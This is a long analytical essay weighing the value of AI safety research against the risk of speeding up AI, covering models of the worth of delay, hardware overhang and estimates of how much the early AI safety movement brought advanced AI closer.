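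The limit matters most once AI systems do AI research, because the number of researchers could then grow very quickly. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, it does not slow progress. If it improves more slowly than the inputs grow but faster than the technology the research is meant to advance, progress still accelerates without bound, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting an explosion.

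Trammell says that very few people have studied which case is likely. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find when extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. This experiment could also help show whether adding alignment researchers speeds up progress, at least on problems with a clear measure of success. It would be less informative about the search for new concepts, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to measure.

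Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs was usually the main constraint on past technology. If so, adding researchers usually helped, which counts against treating Soares's examples as typical of research. Trammell also doubts that copies of one AI system are a good substitute for a varied team, because the copies tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

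### Serial steps in building AI

Building AI may also involve steps that nobody can hurry, and one commenter asked whether Soares had a similar model of AI development. If AI's arrival depends on a long chain of such steps, extra work on the divisible part barely changes the date. For example, suppose AI needs one chain of work lasting 26 years, and 10,000 person-years of other work that is already on course to finish in 20 years. A safety project that happens to complete half of the other work would not bring AI any closer. If the chain takes only ten years, the other work determines the date, and completing half of it could bring AI up to ten years closer.

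The commenter expected Soares to answer that building AI probably requires few long chains of research, if any. This answer is supported by the view, which many people hold, that current methods will lead to advanced AI without fundamentally new insights. Trammell still gives a reason to expect some delay from steps that must happen in order. Training runs contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, and more computing power allows more experiments at once without making each one faster. But this delay matters most when researchers and computing power are abundant. If a shortage of them is the main constraint now, work on the divisible part of AI research does bring AI closer.

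Soares was more favourable to work on the theory of agents and optimisation, even though it might advance AI, partly because it makes progress on the long chunks. In his example, an insight that brings AI two years closer but cuts the longest chunk from 25 years to 20 leaves the field four years to spare instead of one. He still advised researchers to be careful about publishing. Unusual theoretical work is unlikely to speed up AI but could speed it up a lot, while others would probably reach most mainstream results a few months or years later anyway.

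It is hard to know which research belongs to a long chunk. One commenter noted that much of the work that turned out to be slow and sequential had looked easy to divide beforehand. If AI is 26 years away and a chunk takes 25 years, somebody has to choose the right problem within the first year. If nobody can do that, it is less clear that researchers should favour work that looks sequential.

### Early years and late years

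A year of safety research may be worth more when AI is close, because researchers will have more relevant systems to study and more people will take the risk seriously. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the argument that safety work is best done just before anyone builds a dangerous system, so developers should get as close to that point as possible and then stop. Soares agreed that a brief final period might contain many researcher-years, but expected it to last only a few calendar years. That is too short for a 25-year chunk of research unless someone starts well beforehand.

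One commenter defined the late period as the time between understanding roughly how advanced AI will work and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it adds about 0.5% to 1% of the future's value. Cutting the period from two years to one would therefore lose 0.5 to 1 percentage points, whereas cutting it from ten years to nine would lose only 0.08 to 0.15. Another commenter expected the period to be negative, because people might build superintelligence, for example with a genetic algorithm, without first understanding what it consists of.

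Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that efforts to prevent AI from taking over are probably most effective if AI is two to ten years away. Anyone who accepts this has to reject the 25-year chunk, or assume that people have already done most of it. Changing the illustrative arrival date to "2 to 10" years, with the longest chunk still taking "5 to 50", leaves only a 7% chance of finishing in time. Losing a year then lowers that chance by about two percentage points, or nearly a third.

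### Buying time

If time is so valuable, some safety researchers could do more good by delaying AI than by doing research, as Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen argued in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). They suggested that about half of alignment researchers and about 30% of the people who recruit others to the field should work on buying time. Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, listed projects such as new resources on the arguments for AI risk. It gave better coordination and fewer dangerous releases as possible side benefits.

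A reader worked out a break-even condition. Someone who does average research for the *n* years before AI arrives contributes *n* years of work, while someone who spends those years delaying AI by *m* years gives the field's *p* researchers *mp* more years of work between them. Buying time is better if *mp* exceeds *n*. With 300 researchers and ten years left, the person needs to delay AI by only about 12 days in total.

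The blogger Linch, commenting on the post by Wasil and colleagues, found the argument appealing but raised a quantitative objection. If about 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 try to advance AI, buying time is naively 100 times less efficient than alignment research. A reply estimated that the numbers at the frontier were closer to 30 and 3,000. The ratio is still 100, but the other 270 safety researchers would each have only about 11 people to influence.

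How much the number of people advancing AI matters depends on how the delay happens. Another reader thought it makes no difference, because it affects the success of research and of buying time equally. But if 30,000 people are advancing AI and one person prevents *k* researcher-years of their work, AI arrives *k*/30,000 years later. That gives a field of 300 people *k*/100 more researcher-years, so *k* has to be 100, which is Linch's factor, to match one year of research. A regulation or an agreement between companies can delay thousands of people at once, and then the headcount matters much less, though it still matters somewhat because a larger industry can resist harder.

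The reader's calculation values a delay by the total research done during it, which assumes that researchers' contributions add up. Soares's model instead values a delay for the time it gives to research that cannot be hurried. With the illustrative ranges above ("5 to 40" and "5 to 50"), one day of delay is worth about 86 microdooms, regardless of how many researchers there are. Ten years of research at the worked model's mean productivity removes about 12 microdooms, so the break-even delay falls from 12 days to about three and a half hours.

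Neither calculation includes attempts that backfire. One critic warned that people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategy could easily do harm. Slowing the most careful companies now can also use up their lead over less careful ones, a lead they might need later to pause at the most dangerous point.

### The paralysis objection

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), by contrast, argues that safety researchers already worry too much about speeding up AI, and that this fear has begun to paralyse alignment work. The post criticises people who avoid jobs in AI, withhold alignment research or stay away from anything connected with AI. One of its examples is MIRI's 2018 decision to keep most new research private by default.

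According to the post, these choices leave fewer cautious people at the leading companies and fewer jobs for alignment researchers. Those who remain have less access to advanced systems, and their findings are less likely to reach the people who build AI. Public warnings also lose credibility if no prominent AI researchers agree with them. In return, AI development slows only slightly. Readers are left to estimate by how much, although the post's author claimed in the comments that the trade is bad on almost any view of the benefits of delay.

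Some commenters disputed the point about credibility. One argued that people outside the companies are more convincing because their pay doesn't depend on developing AI. The author replied that the best-known outside experts had earned their reputations by publishing ordinary AI research, which newcomers worried about AI now avoid.

In a long reply, a commenter whom another identified as the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes acknowledged many of the drawbacks but recommended judging each case separately. Some actions barely speed up AI and greatly benefit safety, while others do the reverse. He also defended keeping some ideas private. If anyone building advanced AI must first discover an idea, a safety researcher can wait until someone else publishes it and then discuss it freely.

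The illustrative ranges support judging cases separately. If 30,000 people contribute equally to AI progress, one of them brings AI about 18 minutes closer by working for a year. At 3.2 percentage points per lost year, that adds about one microdoom, slightly less than a safety researcher removes in a year at the worked model's mean productivity. An ordinary engineer could plausibly offset that by making an employer a little more careful. But founding a laboratory that brings AI a month closer adds about 2,600 microdooms, which would take about 2,200 researcher-years of safety work to offset.

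## Models of what a year of delay is worth

Risk per year lost is the hardest input in the two-term model to estimate. Calculations so far range from 0.13% to 3.2%. It combines two unknowns: how quickly preparation makes advanced AI safer, and what else could go wrong while the world waits.

### When waiting helps

Let *R* be the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives now, and *k* the fraction by which each year of preparation lowers *R*. Let *s* be the yearly background risk. Assume also that an AI that goes well ends the background risk. Humanity then has to survive the wait and survive AI, and the probability that it does both after waiting *t* years is

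$$P(t)=e^{-st}\left(1-R\,e^{-kt}\right).$$

Waiting a little longer raises this probability as long as

$$s<\frac{kR}{1-R},$$

where *R* is the risk that remains at that moment. The division by 1 − *R* is there because a background catastrophe only costs something if AI would have gone well. If AI were certain to be fatal, waiting would cost nothing. The table gives the break-even background risk per year.

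| Yearly fall in AI risk (*k*) | *R* = 1% | *R* = 10% | *R* = 30% | *R* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.43% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.56% | 2.1% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.20% | 2.2% | 8.6% | 20% |

These values are for a short delay. For a whole year they are slightly lower, for example 4.8% instead of 5%.

As preparation continues, *R* falls, and so does the benefit of another year of delay. Waiting stops helping once *R* reaches *s*/(*k* + *s*), which is 2% if *s* is 0.1% and *k* is 5%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

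In the two-term model, risk per year lost is roughly *kR* − *s*(1 − *R*). This quantity can't exceed *k*, so anyone who puts it at 10% must think a year of preparation removes at least a tenth of the risk.

### McAleese and the other existential risks

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) compares the benefit of a year's delay with the background risks that the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice*. McAleese separates state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes all at once with an event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

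Ord's state risks are small, totaling about 0.003% a year. He put the chance of existential catastrophe per century at 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together, another 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a value between Ord's 10% for the century, which assumes a serious effort to make AI safe, and the 90% or more that he thought possible with no alignment work. He then assumed that each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, so the problem takes about 50 years to solve. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese concluded that humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state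 risk, which by his figures would be about three percentage points.

Counting other new technologies makes the comparison closer. Ord put the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made dangers. McAleese combined these into about 8%, close to Ord's figure for AI. A superintelligence that arrived first could help humanity through these later steps, which is the best argument for speeding up AI. McAleese concluded that speeding up AI might lower total risk if the other step risks are higher than AI risk or rising, and that delay lowers it if they are relatively low or falling. Whether delay is good or bad in his model therefore depends on the yearly risk from other technologies.

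His inputs favour delay more strongly than this conclusion suggests. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.09% a year, an eleventh of the percentage point that a year of research removes. Even if the whole 8% fell within one decade, it would be 0.9% a year, below the break-even value of 2% at an AI risk of 50%.

McAleese didn't give a sensitivity analysis, arguing instead that estimates only need to be within the right order of magnitude because existential risks differ from one another by several orders. That argument works for state risks, where the margin is 300-fold, but not for the other technologies. If a year of research removes 0.1 percentage points of risk instead of 1, the benefit is barely larger than the 0.09% risk those technologies add during the delay.

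The background risk is also uncertain. It could be well above Ord's average in the years just before superintelligence, because early AI systems might make engineered pandemics easier and the approach of a decisive technology might provoke a war between great powers. The risk may also depend on the level of technology reached rather than the number of years that pass. If so, slowing all risky technologies together adds much less background risk than slowing AI alone. McAleese favours this approach, known as differential technological development, though he admits that the necessary coordination would be difficult. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper, as summarised in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that faster growth can shorten the dangerous phase and so raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk in the near term.

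With Ord's full 0.09% and a *k* of 5%, delay helps as long as AI risk is above 1.8%. The programme in the two-term model does net harm only if a lost year adds more than 1.5 percentage points of risk, which on these figures requires an AI risk of about 31%.

### The discount rate in a model of safety spending

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a model in 2022 of when funders should spend their money on AI safety. A single imaginary funder controls all the money and each year divides it between research, influence over AI developers and investment. Research and influence together make up the world's preparedness, and an S-shaped curve converts preparedness into *Q*, the probability that advanced AI goes well. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

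$$U=\int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt.$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density that advanced AI arrives at time *t*, and *d* is a discount rate for other existential risks and for any catastrophe that would make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer set *d* at 2% a year, with a 90% interval of 0.5% to 5%. At 2%, a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022.

Spending cannot change *p*(*t*), so the model directly covers delays in spending, not delays in AI, though it still implies a value for the latter. Delaying AI by a year is worthwhile only if *Q* grows by more than 2% of its value in that time. This is the same condition as in the simple case, with *Q* in place of 1 − *R* and *d* in place of *s*. Cook and Corlouer guessed that *Q* was 10% in 2022, so a year of preparation would at first have to add only a little over 0.2 percentage points. The threshold rises to one point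 when *Q* reaches 50%.

Cook and Corlouer's main result was that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year until 2030, depending on how soon AI arrives and how hard safety is. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. If safety is hard, the best rate is about 35% with a median arrival date of 2030, but only about 8% with a median of 2040. They also varied how fast the money grows, the starting capital, the returns to spending and how far researchers can work in parallel. In a Monte Carlo run over nearly all the inputs, spending a constant 4% to 6% a year did best, although the run used few samples.

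The discount rate can determine whether saving is a mistake or the best plan, and a higher rate favors spending sooner. If the rate is 0.5%, safety problems are hard, and research and influence can easily replace each other, the model's best plan is to save money for a late arrival, even if the median arrival date is 2030.

A commenter thought 2% a year was far too high for existential risks other than AI. Ord's figures support this, implying a rate about 22 times lower. Cook and Corlouer cited a forecast of an 18% chance of global catastrophe this century, but that is only 0.25% a year, and most global catastrophes would leave survivors. The 2% rate is easier to defend if it also covers the chance that someone else solves the problem first, as Cook and Corlouer allowed, but they admitted this was an awkward use of a discount rate.

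Other readers doubted the model's structure. One found that the value of money spent after a warning of imminent AI depended on the unit of currency, and called the quantitative conclusions unreliable. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after such a warning. Another reader suspected that much higher spending would do harm, for example by giving effective altruism a reputation for waste, whereas the model assumes that extra money always helps a little. The estimate of starting capital was also fragile, because more than half of the fortunes behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks later.

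### Bostrom and the people who die while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes a harm of delay that the other two models leave out, the deaths of people who are alive today and might have been saved by superintelligence. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that goes well to cure ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, a mortality of 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, they would keep the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

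Bostrom then lets the launch wait while safety work cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. From his assumptions it follows that waiting raises life expectancy until the risk falls to

$$R^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{k+m_0},$$

where *m*₀ is mortality before the launch (2.5%) and *m*₁ is mortality after it (0.07%). Since *m*₁ is tiny, this is almost the earlier stopping point *s*/(*k* + *s*), with each person's own chance of dying in place of humanity's. The formula reproduces every entry but one in Bostrom's main table of waiting times. For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, he gives 14.3 years, the same as for 80%, while the formula gives 31.4. His figure is probably a misprint.

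If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait in Bostrom's model is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 19%. With the same assumptions about AI, replacing personal mortality with Ord's background risk of 0.09% a year lengthens the wait to 39 years and lowers the risk at launch to 0.9%.

In this model, whether delay helps or hurts depends on the rate of safety progress, *k*. Waiting helps only if *k* is above about 2.4% when the initial risk is 50%, or above about 9.6% when it is 20%. Very fast progress also shortens the best wait, because the safety work is finished sooner.

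Bostrom also varied several value judgments. The next table shows the best waiting time for an initial risk of 50%. Each column adds one assumption to those on its left.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Life-years only | 3% discount rate | Life after launch twice as good | Aversion to gambling with life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
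| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

He concluded that these checks move the recommendations in predictable directions without overturning the basic result. That is fair for the lower two rows, but in the top row the recommendation changes with every added assumption, even though beliefs about AI stay the same.

A more elaborate version separates the years before general AI exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once there is a finished system to study, and assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows. The best pause is then usually between a few months and a few years. In many scenarios, reaching general AI sooner is also better. In one, where general AI is five years away by default and the initial risk is 50%, the best launch date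 is about four years from now. If this is right, losing a year before general AI exists does less harm than cutting a year from the pause, and safety work that brings AI sooner mostly shortens the earlier period.

Critics mainly attacked the choice to count only people now alive. One reader of Bostrom's paper argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another objected that people care about their children's lives and about the world not ending, which a count of life-years leaves out. Bostrom replied that he does not think this person-affecting view is correct overall, and that he examined it as one part of a more complex ethics. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

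The 39-year answer better suits a model that measures existential risk, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be justified in theory if those generations count.

The value of a year of delay differs greatly across the three models. Setting safety progress, *k*, to 5% in each model gives the level of AI risk at which delay stops helping.

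| What waiting costs | Per year | Delay stops helping at an AI risk of |
|---|---|---|
| State risks only (McAleese) | 0.003% | 0.06% |
| State risks and other new technologies (McAleese) | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| Cook and Corlouer's discount rate | 2% | 29% |
| Deaths of people now alive (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 32% |

Published estimates of AI risk mostly fall between the second row and the third. The two expert surveys that McAleese cites gave 5% and 18%, so a person who accepts either figure would favour delay under the costs in the first two rows and oppose it under those in the last two.

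### The value of the future at different arrival dates

All of these calculations treat success as equally good whenever it comes, apart from discounting and the lives lost before it. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* drops that assumption. It compares scenarios in which AI might fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, by 2035 or by 2045. A later date gives institutions more time to prepare and makes it less likely that a handful of people will seize control. But it gives authoritarian countries, China in particular, more influence over what follows, and leaves more years in which other catastrophes could happen.

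Forethought estimates that a future without AI takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 55% to 90% more than if it arrives in 2045. Removing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as removing 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well reduce risk by that much more if AI arrives early. Funders probably can't, because new projects take time to absorb large sums. Work on improving the future, rather than preventing takeover, probably matters most if AI is more than ten years away, because humanity is then more likely to keep control.

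When these estimates are spread over the years between their dates, the value of success grows by 3.3% to 5.1% a year until 2035 and then shrinks by 4.4% to 6.4% a year. Forethought's figures already allow for other catastrophes, so in the simple case the shrinkage replaces *s*. Before 2035, delay helps at any level of AI risk. After 2035, with a *k* of 5%, it helps only if AI risk is above roughly 47% to 56%. The sign then depends mainly on a political judgment about who will lead in AI, which none of the other three models includes.

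Forethought's estimates, which it describes as rough, compare worlds where AI is easy to build with worlds where it is hard. If AI arrives late because it is hard to build, progress will probably also be slower once AI does the research, which gives institutions more time to respond. Postponing an AI that is easy to build would not bring that benefit, so the estimated gain before 2035 is probably too high for a deliberate delay.

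### How a delay can waste itself

Delay is worth less than these models suggest if it raises the risk AI poses when it arrives. A hardware overhang could do this. If chips keep improving while AI development stands still, a large stock of unused computing power builds up, and progress could be explosive when development resumes. Bostrom adds that the world would have had no chance to learn from weaker systems in the meantime. McAleese worries more about the number of developers. Cheap hardware would let small teams build a superintelligence, and these teams might have no safety staff and would be harder to inspect or include in an agreement.

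In the simple case, with a *k* of 5% and Ord's background risk, waiting five years is worth about 11 points if AI risk starts at 50%, but only about two points if it starts at 10%. A person who thinks AI is fairly safe should therefore worry more about an overhang, since a small one is enough to outweigh the gain from waiting.

McAleese suggests slowing hardware as well, or restricting large amounts of it to organisations that take safety seriously. He concedes that chip makers have strong reasons to resist a slowdown. Large laboratories could instead use up the overhang by buying enough hardware to stay at the frontier, but this might bring AI sooner and could easily do more harm than good.

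A pause can also give the lead to less careful developers. Bostrom suggests that work may move to less cooperative states, go underground, or shift to the military if a ban exempts national security. Countries that sign an international agreement may cheat or accuse one another of cheating. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help, and one that lasts too long may become a permanent ban. Enforcing a pause could also push the world towards totalitarian government.

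The strength of these objections depends on the kind of delay. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to spend some of its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But current leads are only a few months long. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects are level, both could stop large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. He also notes that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money to safety research as a compromise.

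Most of Bostrom's list concerns pauses that somebody has to demand or enforce. In the two-term model, time is lost as a side effect of safety work, so a researcher can avoid speeding up AI by keeping a result private, without a treaty, inspectors or police. The overhang and the less careful rivals still reduce the value of a year gained this way, because chips keep improving and competitors keep working whether or not anyone has declared a pause.

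## Estimates for the early AI safety movement

The AI safety movement's record is the hardest case for the two-term model. From about 2000, a small group of writers and researchers warned that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Their warnings helped create a research field that now has more than a thousand people. The warnings may also have helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that have done most to advance AI.

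Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the early discussion. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the internal messages explaining why Lightcone closed its shared office in Berkeley. Habryka wrote that alignment ideas and the communities around them had "played a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three companies. He thought this had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines" and would have preferred a world without any of the three, though he felt quite uncertain. He also suspected that warnings about general AI had made more people want to race towards it than hold back.

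According to one commenter, the movement gave companies such as DeepMind an early start, and their pursuit of general AI instead of narrow products made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models. The commenter said this spending then brought forward better algorithms and chips.

### Estimates from days to decades

The same commenter recalled an earlier conversation in which Habryka seemed to mean a speed-up of more than a decade, rather than 6 to 48 months. The commenter thought the speed-up was under 48 months, even if the movement had given research on general AI a ten-year head start. Habryka replied that a decade in expectation "seems quite extreme", and gave about a 3% chance that people close to the movement had sped up AI by more than that. Another reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, "very angry about what happened", put the expected speed-up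 at around five years. Someone who had helped revive LessWrong in 2017 was surprised that the number was so low, having assumed that people had 10 to 40 years in mind.

Habryka's 3% has a large effect on the mean loss. If there is a 97% chance that the movement cost "0.5 to 4" years and a 3% chance that it cost "10 to 40", with lognormal distributions as before, the mean loss is 2.3 years, and the unlikely case accounts for 28% of it.

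Estimates for single contributions are far smaller. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

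Habryka objected that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect on the industry was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano first found this implausible, but accepted it after Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano estimated that a 2% to 5% increase in investment would bring general AI one or two weeks closer, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought that this investment would speed up general AI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, which would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

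Two other estimates fall in between. In a debate about a grant that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) made to OpenAI, a commenter guessed that employees with effective altruist motives had brought AI 6 months to 3 years closer, and added that most people would give a lower figure. In a separate discussion, another commenter estimated that without OpenAI's bets on larger language models and RLHF, something like ChatGPT would have arrived 3 to 7 years later. The commenter reached that figure by "eyeballing", and it describes the delay to a chatbot, which may differ from the delay to general AI.

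The estimates range from days to years partly because people imagine removing different things from history. If one researcher disappeared, colleagues would do the same work a little later, but if a whole movement disappeared along with three companies, there might be nobody ready to do it for some time. A few days for Christiano and a few years for the movement could therefore both be right.

Christiano suspected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would count the same investment many times over if it were also applied to OpenAI's founding, Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A later commenter in the thread defended Habryka by noting that the variances from independent events have to add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't have to add up to the total standard deviation.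 If yearly investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent events can each shift it by $10 billion. Christiano's accounting rule is still a useful check on large claims, but it rules out fewer of them than he first suggested.

### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations with their founding years and current staff. It counts about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of 1,100. The same author counted 400 in 2022.

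Adding up the organisations' staff over the years gives the field's cumulative labour. If every organisation had its present size from the day it opened, the total to the end of 2025 is about 6,350 researcher-years, about 3,500 of them technical. If each began with one person and grew steadily, the total is about 3,500, with 1,900 technical. The lower estimate is probably more accurate for the early years. The constant-size method gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened, and a reader who was active in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, while the post's data has roughly 50.

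The present headcount may instead be too low. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current count should be 50% to 100% higher. Doubling the higher total gives 12,700 researcher-years. The field is also growing. A comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites a study in which alignment preprints and forum posts rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026.

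Some of this labour might have existed without the movement. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, in which over 60% named a specific recruitment or training project among the most important influences on their career. Some of them might still have entered the field a year or two later without that project. By contrast, the person who had helped to revive LessWrong thought that direct effort on the problem would have been about a hundred times smaller without the people writing there. The next table credits the movement with every researcher-year, which is generous but not absurd.

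### Break-even time for the movement

Suppose each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, or 10,000 microdooms, and each researcher-year removes one microdoom. The third column of the table gives the researcher-years needed to offset each loss. The last two columns give the productivity the field would need for its work up to 2025 to offset each loss.

| Time lost | Risk added (points) | Researcher-years needed at 1 microdoom | Microdooms per year needed from 6,350 researcher-years | The same from 3,500 |
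|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.01 | 110 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 weeks | 0.08 | 770 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 3 | 30,000 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| 48 months | 4 | 40,000 | 6.3 | 11 |
| 5 years | 5 | 50,000 | 7.9 | 14 |
| 10 years | 10 | 100,000 | 16 | 29 |

At one microdoom per researcher-year, the field's work so far offsets a loss of four to eight months. The sign therefore changes near the bottom of the range in the 2023 exchange. Even with the doubled headcount, the work offsets a loss of only 15 months.

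Offsetting a loss of 48 months requires averting 6 to 11 microdooms per researcher-year. Only the highest of Jurkovic's estimates, 29, exceeds that. It would roughly offset even a ten-year loss, but it assumes that the early field succeeded.

Work done after 2025 improves the result. If all 1,100 people stay and the whole field grows at the technical side's 21% a year, they will add about 10,000 researcher-years by the end of 2030 and 36,000 by the end of 2035. Together with past work, the 2035 total is just enough to offset 48 months. But the early movement deserves only part of the credit, because more people would have started worrying about AI without LessWrong as systems became more impressive each year. Most of those researcher-years will also never happen if AI arrives before 2035.

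### Whether someone else would have built it

The commenter who put the loss under 48 months thought the movement had mainly affected when companies started pursuing general AI, and had less effect on when they would finish. Demand from video games would still have funded fast graphics chips, and other industries would have funded better manufacturing. As computing power became cheaper, more people could have tried large models, until one of them persuaded an investor. The resulting hardware overhang would have let a late starter catch up quickly, so a ten-year delay at the start might have shrunk to less than four years at the end. Habryka also expected hardware to become cheap enough within a decade for somebody to try what AI companies were doing in 2023.

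This reasoning works if hardware is the main limit on progress. The commenter who gave the 3-to-7-year estimate contrasted that case with a world limited by ideas, where each insight has to come before the next and an early discovery brings forward everything after it. OpenAI did some good if hardware is the limit, because researchers got language models to study earlier while the date of general AI stayed the same, but it mostly used up the time left before general AI if ideas are the limit. The commenter thought both extremes were false but the ideas-limited world was closer to the truth.

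The history of the main ideas partly supports each side. As a participant in the RLHF debate pointed out, the transformer was introduced by ordinary researchers working on language at Google. Alec Radford then trained transformers to predict large amounts of text. This work had no connection to alignment, but he did it at OpenAI, which might not have existed without the movement.

David Manheim wrote a fictional history in which nobody took general AI seriously, DeepMind and OpenAI never existed, and language models spread quietly through the back offices of large companies. Progress is slower at first. By 2027, much better hardware is available, and when companies discover the value of scale, they catch up with a fast real-world forecast almost at once. Few people are worried by then. If the two-term model uses this story as its counterfactual, time lost is near zero and nearly all the researchers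 are there because of the movement, so the movement did a great deal of good.

Manheim said that the story is not evidence. The catching up also depends partly on an invented event. During the pandemic, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms. Without this licensing, a world that spent less on AI would probably have had fewer chips in 2027, and the delay would have been longer.

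Replaceability also reduces the movement's benefits. One critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it can't have achieved much for safety either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. In the two-term model, if half of what the movement did would have happened without it, both terms are halved and the sign stays the same. Replaceability can turn a negative estimate positive only if the companies were easier to replace than the researchers. That is plausible, because profit would have attracted someone to AI eventually, while few people had a commercial reason to study how AI might end the world. But companies have a commercial reason to make their systems follow instructions, and some safety research helps with that.

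The assumption that a competitor always steps in may also fail for a large enough company. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might kill everyone, governments would take notice. That argument applies to companies at their present size, since the closure of an obscure start-up in 2012 would not have alarmed anyone.

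### Whether the early years were cheap

If safety research achieved little before language models existed, losing some of those years did little harm. A commenter in the discussion of OpenAI argued that older writing on alignment often assumed a general AI would work more like a computer program than like a human mind, and that language models had since undermined this assumption. On that view, most early research was a dead end and a few more years of it would not have helped. Christiano held a milder version. He expected the great majority of effective safety work to come once researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, and noted that little work done in a typical week of 2018 reduced AI risk.

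Another participant restated the argument in terms of preparation time, the time between the first systems that researchers can usefully study and the arrival of general AI. If OpenAI brought both language models and general AI forward by four years, preparation time is unchanged. If it brought general AI forward by four years but language models by only three, researchers lost one useful year. At one point of risk per useful year, the harm then falls from four points to one, and the researcher-years needed fall from 40,000 to 10,000. If language models moved further than general AI, the movement would have gained time. The participant's best guess was that language models arrive a fairly predictable time before general AI, because they are useful enough to pay for its development.

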